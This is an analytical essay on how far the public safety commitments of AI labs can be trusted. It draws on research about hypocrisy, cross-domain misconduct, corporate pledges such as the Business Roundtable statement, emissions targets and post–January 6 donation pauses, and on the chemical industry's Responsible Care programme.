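When a company makes a promise but resists being legally bound by it, that is some evidence that the company may not keep it, because a legal duty costs more to a company that expects to break it. Suppose a lab would lose $100 million, mostly in reputation, if it were found in violation. A lab that intends to keep its promise might put the chance of such a finding at 2%, to allow for honest mistakes and hostile readings, so the duty has an expected cost of $2 million. A lab that thinks it may well break the promise might put the chance at 40%, for an expected cost of $40 million, and so has far more reason to keep the promise out of the legal document.

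The first lab has some reason too, since even $2 million is worth avoiding if nobody gives it credit for accepting the risk. A cautious lawyer would advise any client to bind itself to as little as the law allows. A voluntary policy may also cover more than the statute does, or change so often that a company would not want to justify each revision to a regulator. A fuller document also gives accusers more possible violations to allege. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with a model release, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

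If 70% of reliable labs and 90% of unreliable ones would file the thinner document, then filing it lowers the estimated chance that a lab is reliable from 50% to about 44%. By the same figures, filing the full policy would raise it to 75%. Anthropic therefore passed up an easy way to make its promises much more believable. This choice is more worrying than a restrictive clause about training data, because it concerns the safety promises themselves. It also undercuts the argument in Anthropic's own letter. If the law was supposed to stop competition from eroding safety policies, Anthropic should have filed the policy that most needed protecting.

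### Google and Meta

The gap between public support and private lobbying is smaller for Google and Meta, mainly because they have asked for less regulation. Google lobbied European officials to put the AI Act's strictest duties on companies that use AI for risky purposes, instead of on those that build general-purpose models. Microsoft argued the same. The principle is coherent, but it also relieves both companies of much of the burden. Meta opposed SB 1047 alongside OpenAI. When the European code was ready in 2025, Google signed it and Meta refused. By May 2026, super PACs backed by Google and Meta had spent a combined $10.7 million on ten races for California's legislature, according to Politico.

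Meta also signed the Seoul commitments, so its opposition to binding rules matters as much as OpenAI's. But because Meta seldom calls for regulation, that opposition rarely contradicts its public statements. A forecaster who counted only contradictions would rate Meta as more reliable on this subject than OpenAI or Anthropic, although it has shown less willingness than either to let anyone enforce its promises. The better measure is which binding rules a company has accepted, regardless of what it said beforehand.

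### Deception, drafting or advantage

Critics such as Nemitz think the public support for regulation is mostly for show. If they are right, we would expect OpenAI to have tried to weaken or block each binding rule and to have endorsed one only when it was too late to matter. Its record up to the end of 2025 looks much like that. Its letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 both praised safety and proposed alternatives that would have bound OpenAI less. The liability shield also fits the critics' view, but OpenAI's support for Illinois's audits does not, and neither does its request to extend SB 53 to models in training. That extension would have covered the incident that had just embarrassed the company.

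The labs say they want regulation but object to particular bills. Anthropic's conduct supports this fairly well, because it backed SB 53 while it was still unclear whether the bill would become law. OpenAI's conduct supports it only from 2026. Before then, OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state rules even though the federal rules it said it preferred did not exist.

OpenAI may have concluded that some regulation was coming and that it should choose the mildest kind. Lehane more or less said so. This would explain why OpenAI has favoured disclosure and audits while backing a shield against liability. In July, Lehane was still warning states against "mission creep" and against conducting their own highly technical reviews of models (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane, 2026). If so, OpenAI isn't lying when it endorses a law, but its support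 would probably weaken if the political pressure did.

Others suspect that the labs want rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a "moat" around established labs if they eventually applied to more companies. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies cannot absorb the costs of regulation as easily as large ones. But SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI has asked legislators to exempt startups. The trade groups that fought SB 53 complained instead that it was too lenient on small developers of dangerous models.

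The suspicion is more plausible when applied to other large labs. A law that requires what OpenAI and Anthropic already do adds little to their burden and more to that of a competitor that does less. But a lab that sincerely wanted to keep its promises would ask for the same law, because keeping them would no longer put it at a disadvantage. A lab's support for a rule can distinguish the two motives only when the rule would burden the lab at least as much as its rivals. An annual audit requirement may be such a rule, if the labs write frameworks specific enough for an auditor to find them in breach.

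## Does conduct in one area predict conduct in another?

Critics who judge a lab's safety promises by its lawsuits or lobbying assume that conduct in one area predicts conduct in another. People often make the same assumption about each other, and distrust a colleague who preaches one thing and does another even when the hypocrisy has nothing to do with work. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how strongly people react to inconsistency, but most of the recent evidence on whether that reaction is a good guide to later conduct comes from finance and accounting.

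### How people judge inconsistency

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns a misdeed seems to imply that they don't commit it, so a hypocrite gets undeserved credit. In two of the paper's four studies, condemning bad behaviour made a person seem more moral, and did so more convincingly than a plain statement that the person behaved well.

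Another of the studies, run online, described a character who downloaded music illegally. Participants judged the character more harshly for condemning illegal downloads than for falsely denying having made any, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. The researchers also tested reactions to "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit sometimes doing it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it.

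This helps explain the mockery of Anthropic's complaint about distillation. By complaining about copying, Anthropic seemed to claim a clean record, despite its settlement over pirated books. The results also suggest that a lab can avoid much of the charge of hypocrisy by being frank, as Lehane was about OpenAI's reasons for working with the states. Outsiders can learn something about OpenAI's motives from his frankness, but it doesn't make the company any more willing to accept the losses a pause would bring.

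People react similarly to companies. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz showed people a company's statement about social responsibility and reports of conduct that contradicted it. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the conduct than afterwards. That seems reasonable, since a company that speaks first has gone back on its word, while one that speaks afterwards may be trying to reform. But the contradiction made the company look more hypocritical in either order. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, a later paper by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, distinguishes two routes to this impression. People may think that a company has deceived them, or they may notice only that its behaviour is inconsistent. A company can therefore seem hypocritical to people who have no evidence that it deceived anyone.

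Political scientists have run similar experiments about leaders, because the theory of tying hands assumes that the public punishes those who back down. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz asked Americans about a president who threatens to use force and then doesn't. Respondents disapproved, but less so if the president said that new information had justified the change. In *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), Evers, Fisher and Schaaf write that earlier research consistently found that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who endanger the country's credibility.

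The public also punishes leaders who promise restraint and then act. PoliSciData's *Threats vs Promises* summarises a survey experiment, with representative samples from the United States and other countries, in which presidents lost significant support both for abandoning threats and for entering conflicts they had promised to avoid. Respondents evidently objected to leaders breaking their word, not just to weakness. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* reports that presidents can change the size of the penalty through their rhetoric alone. If the same is true of companies, a lab risks a larger backlash for breaking a firm promise than a vague one, so outsiders should give firm promises more credit.

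All of these experiments measure how observers judge inconsistency, not whether those judgements are right. The characters were mostly fictional, so nobody could check whether, for example, the music downloader also cheated an employer. In the cost model, the experiments are evidence about R, the reputational loss from breaking a promise, but not about how much a company values keeping it.

Even as evidence about R, they are only partly encouraging. A lab knows much more about its models than the public does, so it can claim to have new information that outsiders cannot check. If people are as forgiving of labs as they are of presidents, a lab with a plausible excuse may lose little by breaking a promise.

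### Children who cheated

To find out whether conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another, researchers have to observe the same people in both. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this in the 1920s with about 11,000 American schoolchildren. Their *Studies in Deceit* (1928) describes tests that gave children a chance to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In one test, children marked their own schoolwork after the researchers had secretly copied the original answers.

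A child who cheated on one kind of test was only somewhat more likely to cheat on another. The correlations between different kinds of test averaged about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with 40% of those who were honest on the first. Children behaved more consistently when the tests were more alike.

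A single test is a noisy measure of honesty, so a longer record should predict better. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the correlation between a child's total score on k tests and the result of one further test is

r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)r)

When single tests correlate with each other at 0.2, the combined score on nine tests correlates with a further test at about 0.37. Adding more tests could never raise this above 0.45, the square root of 0.2, because the further test is still a single noisy event. A decision to pause would also be a single event, so if labs are no more consistent than these children, even a complete record of a lab's conduct in other areas would leave a good deal of doubt about that decision.

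The formula also assumes that the tests have nothing in common except the child's honesty, and a list of one lab's contradictions probably doesn't meet that assumption.

### Executives' private lives

Adults who run companies are a closer comparison. *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) examined whether chief executives and chief financial officers had previously broken the law and whether they owned luxury goods. Executives who had broken the law were more likely to commit fraud, but those who owned luxury goods were not. Chief executives who owned luxury goods did, however, oversee looser controls at their companies.

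*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) examines conduct that is legal but breaks trust. In 2015 hackers released the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website that advertised affairs to married people. The researchers matched its paying users, by name and billing address, to people whose professional records they could examine.

| Group | Number with misconduct | Paying users among them | Paying users in comparison group |
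|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers with substantial complaints | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers with recent misconduct | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in federal white-collar fraud suits | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The comparison groups were similar people with no such record. The researchers compared police officers with colleagues of similar age and experience in the same district, and financial advisers with others at the same firm in the same county. They compared the fraud defendants with financial advisers, and the difference was only marginally significant. It was clearer when they compared the defendants with chief executives and chief financial officers instead.

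Police officers who paid for the website had 2.4 times the odds of misconduct of those who didn't, after controlling for age and experience. For financial advisers, the odds were 2.2 times as high after also controlling for qualifications. Among police officers, the gap in use of the website was largest for those with ten or more complaints.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that their findings count against the view that ethics depend mostly on the situation, which psychologists have often cited Hartshorne and May to support. Yet the two results are about the same size. In the example of the two cheating tests, a child who cheated on one had 2.25 times the odds of cheating on the other as a child who didn't, which could be called a lot of carry-over or a little, depending largely on emphasis.

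The police figures also give a likelihood ratio, because they show how common the warning sign is in each group. Dividing 1.3% by 2.9% gives about 0.45, which would lower a 50% forecast of good conduct to 31%. This is a much larger drop than the illustrative four points for a double standard over training data. The sign is informative because it is so rare among officers with clean records. Its absence would raise the forecast only from 50% to 50.4%.

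The researchers also looked at companies, which had about a 5.6% chance each year between 2008 and 2014 of facing a shareholder class action or having to correct their accounts. That chance was 5.6 percentage points higher if the chief executive or chief financial officer was a paying user, after controlling for the executives' age, sex and tenure and the company's size, profitability, debt and market valuation. The difference fell only to 5.0 points when the researchers also controlled for state and industry. Results were similar when they controlled for executives' legal infractions, so infidelity seems to help predict these problems beyond the infractions that Davidson and colleagues studied.

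Only 95 of these executives were paying users, so the estimate depends on a small group. Even doubled, the risk was fairly low, and in most years a company run by someone who used the website had no such problem.

Past misconduct predicted further misconduct better than infidelity did. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that financial advisers who had offended before were five times as likely to offend as other advisers. Someone judging whether a lab will keep an expensive safety promise should therefore look first at whether it kept earlier safety promises, and use its conduct in other areas when that record is incomplete.

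### Companies that break more than one law

Companies can also be consistent or inconsistent across areas in ways that have little to do with any one person. *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021) compared government records of wage theft, which includes unpaid overtime and pay below the minimum wage, with later enforcement actions and shareholder settlements over the companies' accounts. The study covered large American public companies from 2004 to 2015 and controlled for factors such as size, debt and profitability.

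Raghunandan found no significant link overall between wage theft and financial misconduct. A company was 0.9 percentage points less likely to commit financial misconduct in or just after a year of wage theft, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimate is precise enough to make an increase of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

However, companies were less likely to commit financial misconduct while their wage theft was undetected, and more likely to do so once inspectors had caught them. Raghunandan argues that the two offences are alternative ways of improving reported profits. A company that is underpaying its workers has less need to falsify its accounts. Once it has been caught, further wage theft brings heavier penalties and closer inspection, so falsifying the accounts becomes more attractive by comparison.

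If labs behave like this, misconduct in one area could accompany better conduct in another, at least for a time. A lab that saves money by taking data without permission may be under less pressure to save money on testing. If a court then stops it from taking the data, outsiders should watch its safety spending more closely, even though its handling of data has improved.

But Raghunandan mainly compared each company with itself in other years. This removes any lasting differences between companies, so the result can't show whether some are generally less honest than others. Miller (2024), in *Non-financial corporate misconduct and earnings restatements*, compared companies with one another, using nearly 49,000 annual observations of about 6,300 firms. Miller asked whether firms that regulators had penalised over matters such as safety, pollution or wages were more likely to have to restate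 (correct) accounts they had already published.

Miller matched each penalised company with similar ones in its industry and found that a penalty raised the chance of a restatement in some later year by 7.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 22%. In the year of the penalty, the increase was only 1.5 points. The estimate for later years depends heavily on the matching, since the raw correlation between penalties and later restatements implies a gap of only about two points.

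Miller's result suggests that some companies have more trouble with rules than others, but not necessarily because they are dishonest. Many restatements correct innocent mistakes, and a company with poor internal controls may neglect both safety rules and accounting rules. Poor controls would still be a bad sign for a lab's procedural promises, because a disorganised company can miss a reporting deadline or skip a test without intending to. However, Miller reports that Kedia and colleagues (2017) found that violations of product-safety, antitrust, worker-safety and environmental rules predicted later financial fraud.

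Official records may also understate misconduct by companies with good reputations. Tran and O'Sullivan (2020), in *The relationship between corporate social responsibility, financial misstatements and SEC enforcement actions*, found that companies with better records on social responsibility faced fewer enforcement actions from the Securities and Exchange Commission. They attribute this partly to such companies misstating their accounts less often and partly to their reputation itself making enforcement less likely. A lab known for caring about safety could benefit in the same way, so a clean official record would be weaker evidence of good conduct for that lab than for one that regulators already distrust.

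Some of the best evidence in Raghunandan's study links wage theft to incentives. Companies were about 14% more likely to commit wage theft in years when they just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that pressure to reach a target was part of the cause. Between 2008 and 2013, two American appeals courts made it harder to hold executives personally liable for wage theft, and three others made it easier. Wage theft rose by four percentage points, from an overall average of about 9%, among companies based where liability had fallen. It fell by about two points where liability had risen, though that estimate is less certain.

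The court ruling didn't change those companies' character, so their response supports the argument from incentives. It also means that a lab's past conduct is a good guide only while the consequences of misbehaving stay roughly the same. Rules can also move misconduct elsewhere. Miller describes research in which Raghunandan and Ruchti (2022) found that after safety inspectors penalised companies in one state, those companies had fewer violations there but more in other states.

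### What carries over to the labs

Most of these studies concern people or companies that broke the law or deceived somebody, but most of the labs' inconsistencies are lawful and many are open. Pleading fair use in court, forbidding customers to train competing models and asking a governor for a milder bill are ordinary business conduct. The executives with luxury goods, whose tastes were easy to criticise but did not predict that they would commit fraud themselves, may be a better comparison than the executives with legal records.

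Conduct is also weaker evidence when it is common. Infidelity was informative because few well-behaved professionals used the website, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban training competing models, so the ban does little to distinguish between them.

Companies also change leaders. Griffin and colleagues found no link between corporate infractions and infidelity among executives below the top two posts, so such evidence may apply more to particular people than to the company. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the 2016 email about becoming less open, left OpenAI in 2024. Musk, who answered "Yup," now competes with OpenAI, so his answer is better evidence about xAI. Altman and Zuckerberg still run the companies they made promises for, so what they said and did years ago remains relevant.

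Downloading pirated books is among the labs' closest matches to the conduct in these studies. As in wage theft, a company under pressure to perform took something without paying for it. The match is closer for Anthropic than for Meta, because a judge held that Anthropic's downloads were not fair use.

Several Chinese labs would belong in the same group if they deceived Anthropic or their own customers as Anthropic alleges. The evidence against them is less settled than the evidence about the books because much of it comes from a competitor.

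OpenAI's founding statement was not illegal, but it resembles the conduct in these studies in that it could mislead recruits while the founders privately planned to share less. OpenAI's later claim that it "has supported" SB 53 is a much milder example of a misleading statement. The lobbying concerns safety more directly, but it is less like the conduct in these studies.

Even the closest matches don't justify using the likelihood ratio from the police study. Only about one in 75 well-behaved officers used the website, but at least two leading labs downloaded pirated books, which suggests the practice was fairly common in the industry. If half of reliable labs and 70% of unreliable ones would have done it, the ratio is 0.71, and a 50% forecast falls to about 42%. That effect is about twice as large as that of the double standard over training data, but much smaller than that of a broken promise.

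Davidson and colleagues, Griffin and colleagues, and Raghunandan also all studied whether people or companies would go on to commit fraud or other misconduct. None of them followed companies that had publicly promised to behave better, though later research did so for signatories of the Business Roundtable's pledge. For a lab, the nearest equivalents to the misconduct they studied are concealing a failed test, reporting an incident late or making a false statement about whether it has followed its framework. A record of unlawful shortcuts or deception is a stronger reason to expect these than to expect a lab to release a model that its own leaders think is dangerous.

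## What happened to corporate pledges in other fields

The labs' safety promises are only a few years old, and few have yet become expensive to keep. Companies in other industries have made public promises for much longer, and researchers and watchdogs have tracked what some of those companies did afterward. The closest comparisons are pledges that each company was responsible for keeping on its own, with no industry body to enforce them.

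### The promise to serve everyone

On August 19, 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a group of the heads of America's largest companies. Since 1997 the group had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, the executives declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", including employees, customers, suppliers and communities, and promised to protect the environment, but they set no targets or dates.

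To test whether signatories kept the pledge, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of them with 3,961 other public companies. Because signatories are unusually large, the researchers weighted the other companies to match the signatories' average size, profitability, growth and debt, as well as the spread around those averages. Large companies that resembled the signatories therefore had much more influence on the comparison than tiny ones, which had almost none. The researchers also adjusted for differences between industries.

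They then counted penalties of more than $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies in 2018, the last full year before the statement, and 2020, the first full year after it. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have at least one violation in a year (roughly 65% against 44%). The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. None of these gaps narrowed significantly after the firms signed, and adding data from 2017 and 2021 produced similar results.

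The fines were usually small, with a median of under $10,000 for breaking workplace safety rules, but federal law keeps such fines low, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal think the real harm was probably much greater. They found no significant difference in two kinds of more serious misconduct, which they measured by major settlements with employees and by shareholder settlements or sanctions from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The results don't show that the signatories behaved worse in every respect, but they do show that an observer who took the signature as a sign of better conduct, then or later, would have been wrong on these measures.

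One possible reason is that companies with poor records had more to gain from signing, because the statement might distract from those records. Raghunandan and Rajgopal couldn't test this directly, but they compared the original signatories with 40 companies that signed later. Only the original signatories had worse records than their peers, though 40 late signers are too few to be sure of the contrast. The usual logic of costly signals would suggest that the original signatories were more sincere, because they took a bigger risk by signing before they could know how investors and the public would react. Earlier research that the two cite found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing, which suggests that they didn't expect to change how their companies worked.

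### Why another study found the opposite

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, defend the statement as a meaningful if "fuzzy" signal. They argue that signing is riskier for a dishonest chief executive than for an honest one, because the dishonest one is more likely to be publicly shamed later. Much of their evidence comes from ESG scores, which are rating firms' assessments of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. In 2019, signatories scored about 12.5 points out of 100 higher than other public companies on both human rights and treatment of the workforce, after controlling for size and finances. They were still ahead on most measures in 2021. Their community relations scores also improved faster than those of other companies. The evidence that their workforce scores improved faster is weaker.

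The same companies had better scores for how they treated workers and more penalties for breaking labour law. Both findings can be correct because scores and penalties measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher overall scores from the same rating firm. Their earlier research had found that ESG scores rise with the amount a company discloses and have little to do with its emissions or its compliance with the law. A company can therefore improve its score by publishing a detailed safety policy in the same year that inspectors fine it for unsafe workplaces.

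Dammann and Lawrence reply that this objection doesn't matter for their purpose, since investors who care about ESG scores can use the signature to predict them. That is fair, but someone forecasting whether a company will keep a promise needs to know about its conduct. Anyone who judges AI labs by their published documents could likewise be misled about the labs' conduct.

Dammann and Lawrence also report one finding about conduct. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia. This is a better test than a rating because leaving a country usually costs money, and few companies could have foreseen the choice when they signed. However, the statement didn't mention Russia and is connected to the decision to leave only by its references to human dignity. The result also depends on the method.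 With a different statistical model, the gap is anywhere from 10 to 33 points, and when the researchers also counted companies that only suspended or scaled back their Russian business, the difference was no longer reliably significant. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the signature meant something.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

The Roundtable's statement was too general for anyone to say which signatories broke it. A carbon emissions target has a number and a date, which makes it more like a promise to publish a safety report by a certain day. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They used the companies' reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered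 most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets before the outcome was due. Some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, and others seem to have dropped it because they were going to miss it. Where the researchers could work out the outcome of these targets from disclosed emissions, 63% would have been missed. If that proportion holds for all 320, about 72% of all the companies met their targets and 28% missed them.

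The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies in high-emitting industries, where cuts are often harder to make, were less likely to report success, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Only two energy companies reported a failure, but about 39% had targets that disappeared.

The 88 admitted failures drew little attention, and the press covered only three of them. Share prices did not react measurably in the days after the results came out, and neither did media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals over the following year. When companies had first announced such targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved, though investors had not reacted then either.

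This matters for R, the cost model's term for the reputational loss from breaking a promise. R depends on how likely people are to find out and on how much damage the company would suffer if they did. Suppose a headline about a missed target would cost a company $200 million. If three failures in 88 make the news, the expected loss is only about $7 million. Even a company that would hate to be caught then has little reason to spend much on keeping its promise, and it has already received good publicity for making it.

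The problem is worse because only companies that admitted their failure made the news. Of the 88 companies, 26 admitted it in their own sustainability reports, and three of those received coverage. Admitting failure therefore carried about a 12% chance of coverage, or an expected loss of $23 million in the example. Publicity does seem to hurt companies. In the ten trading days after headlines about their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little, since share prices move for many reasons, but they suggest that investors usually didn't react to missed targets more because they didn't know about them than because they didn't care.

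Jiang and colleagues also found that failed and vanished targets were both less common in countries with a freer press, and that companies whose emissions drew more media attention were more likely to meet their targets. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance. This would be expected if they had noticed that failure went unpunished, but the study doesn't show that this was the reason.

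More targets disappeared in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information. The researchers suggest that dropping a target there may harm a company less than openly missing it. The new state laws on AI could have a similar side effect, since a lab that expects to miss a commitment can rewrite its safety framework first, though it would have to do so publicly.

### Donations after January 6

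Emissions targets seldom require a company to give up an advantage that its rivals keep. Pledges to withhold political donations are a better test of whether companies will do so. After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, 147 Republican members of Congress still voted against certifying the presidential election result. Within days, many companies promised to stop or pause donations to those members from corporate PACs, the committees through which companies pass employees' contributions to candidates.

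According to CREW, a Washington watchdog group, at least 231 companies and industry groups pledged to stop, pause or reconsider their donations. Within a year, 130 of them had started giving again. After two years, only 65, or 28%, had still not resumed. CREW is openly hostile to the objectors, but PACs must report their donations, so anyone can check the count. CREW also acknowledges that some pledges were temporary, so not every company that resumed donating broke its pledge.

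*The January 6 corporate accountability index*, from the progressive newsletter Popular Information, groups the pledges by what each company promised, with figures through February 2023. Indirect donations here are those to party committees and similar groups that support many of the objectors.

| Pledge | Gave nothing to objectors | Gave indirectly only | Gave directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop donating to the objectors | 25 | 9 | 24 |
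| Pause all PAC donations | 19 | 13 | 73 |

Of the companies that named the objectors in their pledge, 43% gave them nothing, compared with 18% of those that announced a general pause. Part of the difference is that a company can end a general pause without breaking a promise. More determined companies may also have chosen more specific wording. Whatever the reason, a specific pledge was a better predictor of what a company would do.

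Even specific wording left room for argument. The insurer Cigna promised to end its support for any official who "hindered a peaceful transition of power," then gave $217,500 to 46 of the objectors. It said that voting in Congress is by definition part of a peaceful transition. Disney's pledge not to donate to the objectors covered only 2021, so its donations to three of them in 2022 did not technically break it.

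Four of the companies that later signed the White House AI commitments are in the index, and their conduct varied. Microsoft promised not to fund the objectors and, as of February 2023, had not. Facebook, now Meta, had paused all its donations and had given the objectors nothing. Google gave nothing directly but donated $60,000 to party committees that support them. Amazon suspended donations to the objectors over what it called an "unacceptable attempt to undermine a legitimate democratic process," but resumed them in September 2022. It then said the suspension was "not intended to be permanent," although its original statement had given no end date. Four years after the riot, Popular Information's *10 corporations that kept their promises after January 6, 2021* listed the pledgers it could identify as still giving the objectors nothing, and none of these four was among them.

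Companies that depended on government business were among the first to resume donating. The Hill's *Few companies stick with pledge to shut off funding for GOP objectors* reported that defence contractors were soon donating to objectors on the committees that control military spending. Republicans also expected to win back Congress, and Timothy Werner, who studies corporate responsibility at the University of Texas, said of the companies, "They don’t want to do anything to limit their access." A company that held out while its competitors donated risked having less influence than they did. A lab would face much the same kind of competitive pressure during a pause, though on a far larger scale.

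Pressure from staff and the public, by contrast, encouraged companies to withhold donations. Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations*, found that companies were more likely to freeze donations if their employees and Twitter followers leaned towards the Democrats, and that many companies that resumed donated at a much lower rate than before. In the first year, PAC money to the objectors fell by nearly two-thirds, according to CBS News' *Most, but not all, corporations kept their post-January 6 PAC pledges*. The pledges therefore changed companies' behavior for a while, though most didn't last.

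### Lobbying against one's own goals

None of these studies examines whether a company's inconsistent positions could have been used to predict that it would break its pledge. The closest parallel to the argument about AI labs would be the case of a company that promises to cut its emissions while lobbying against climate policy.

In 2023 InfluenceMap, an environmental research group, assessed 293 large companies and found that 58% of those with a net-zero or similar target were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because their lobbying conflicted with their goals (reported by Trellis). The risk was significant at 21.5% of the companies and moderate at 36.5%, according to Sludge's *Hundreds of Companies Are Undermining Their Climate Pledges With Lobbying* (2023). Catherine McKenna, who chaired a United Nations expert group on net-zero pledges, said the commitments of companies that lobby this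 way are "simply not credible" (Euronews, 2023).

McKenna was making the same inference that critics make about AI labs, but InfluenceMap's figures don't test it. They show that companies' lobbying often conflicts with their targets, but they don't show whether those companies later missed the targets. InfluenceMap also chose companies for which it could find enough data, and it counted lobbying by their trade associations, which may take positions that some members dislike.

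It is hard to find any study that checks whether companies that lobby against their stated goals miss them more often. Raghunandan and Rajgopal come close. They estimate that the Roundtable's signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as similar companies did, though the gap is much smaller among companies that lobby at all. But they measured total spending, which includes lobbying that fits the statement, and didn't check whether the signatories that lobbied most also broke the most rules.

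A proper test would match companies' lobbying records with the outcomes of their emissions targets and account for differences in what it costs them to cut emissions. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying* describes research which found that companies with high emissions are more likely to lobby against climate policy. Companies in high-emitting industries also report meeting their targets less often. Differences in cost would therefore tend to make lobbying and missed targets go together even if lobbying were unrelated to a company's sincerity.

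A forecaster could still use the lobbying as a sign that a promise will be expensive to keep. But it would add little for someone who already knew the cost, unless companies that lobby against their goals are also worse at meeting them than equally polluting companies that don't. Likewise, if the AI lab with the most to lose from a pause also lobbies hardest against safety laws, outsiders may learn more from the lobbying about C, the cost of keeping the promise, than about V, the value the lab puts on keeping it. For now, McKenna's inference is plausible but untested, and critics of the labs can't cite climate pledges as proof of their own inference.

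### Base rates for the labs

The studies give a rough idea of how often companies keep public promises. Between 61% and 72% met their emissions targets. Only 28% of all the companies and groups that pledged to withhold donations kept their pledges for two years, as did 43% of the companies whose pledges named the objectors. The Roundtable's statement was too vague to break, so it gives no rate.

Before looking at a particular lab, a reader might therefore start with about a 65% chance that it will keep a measurable promise that doesn't put it behind its rivals, such as publishing a report on time. For a specific promise that puts the lab at a disadvantage to rivals who never made it, 40% seems more reasonable. The 40% figure is more relevant to a pause, but it is less reliable because it comes from 58 companies that made their pledges in a hurry during a political crisis. The choice of starting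 figure still matters far more than the double standard over training data, which would lower a 40% forecast only to 36% on the earlier illustrative figures.

AI differs from these cases in ways that could move the figure up or down. There are only a handful of leading labs, so an average over hundreds of companies is a weaker guide to any one of them, and a single chief executive's views can matter a great deal. Reporters and watchdogs also follow the labs far more closely than anyone followed emissions targets. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, news outlets reported it that month. This scrutiny should make the labs more reluctant to break a promise in public. It has much less effect on promises about internal work, such as running a test properly, because outsiders may learn of a failure only if the lab admits it.

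The stakes are higher for AI labs than for companies that pledged not to donate to some politicians. A company that refuses to donate loses a little influence, whereas a lab that paused for a long time could lose billions of dollars and its place among the leaders. But a lab's managers may also believe that releasing a dangerous model could kill people, perhaps including themselves, and no company had a comparable reason to keep its donation pledge.

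Partial compliance also achieves less in AI than in these other fields. A company that gets most of the way to its emissions target still prevents most of the pollution it promised to, and a two-thirds fall in donations still reduced the objectors' funding. A lab that withholds two dangerous models but releases a third may prevent very little harm.

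## When industries regulated themselves

A company can more easily keep an expensive promise if its rivals have to keep the same one. Some industries have therefore tried self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own common rules. If this works, AI labs could protect their safety promises from competitive pressure by agreeing on shared rules, whatever their positions on copyright or lobbying suggest about them. The chemical, nuclear and car industries have all tried self-regulation, with very different results.

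### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada four years earlier.

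Every member of the association had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

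*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution by following 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law requires all but the smallest plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They scored each plant by how far its weighted emissions were above or below the level expected for a plant of its size and type that year.

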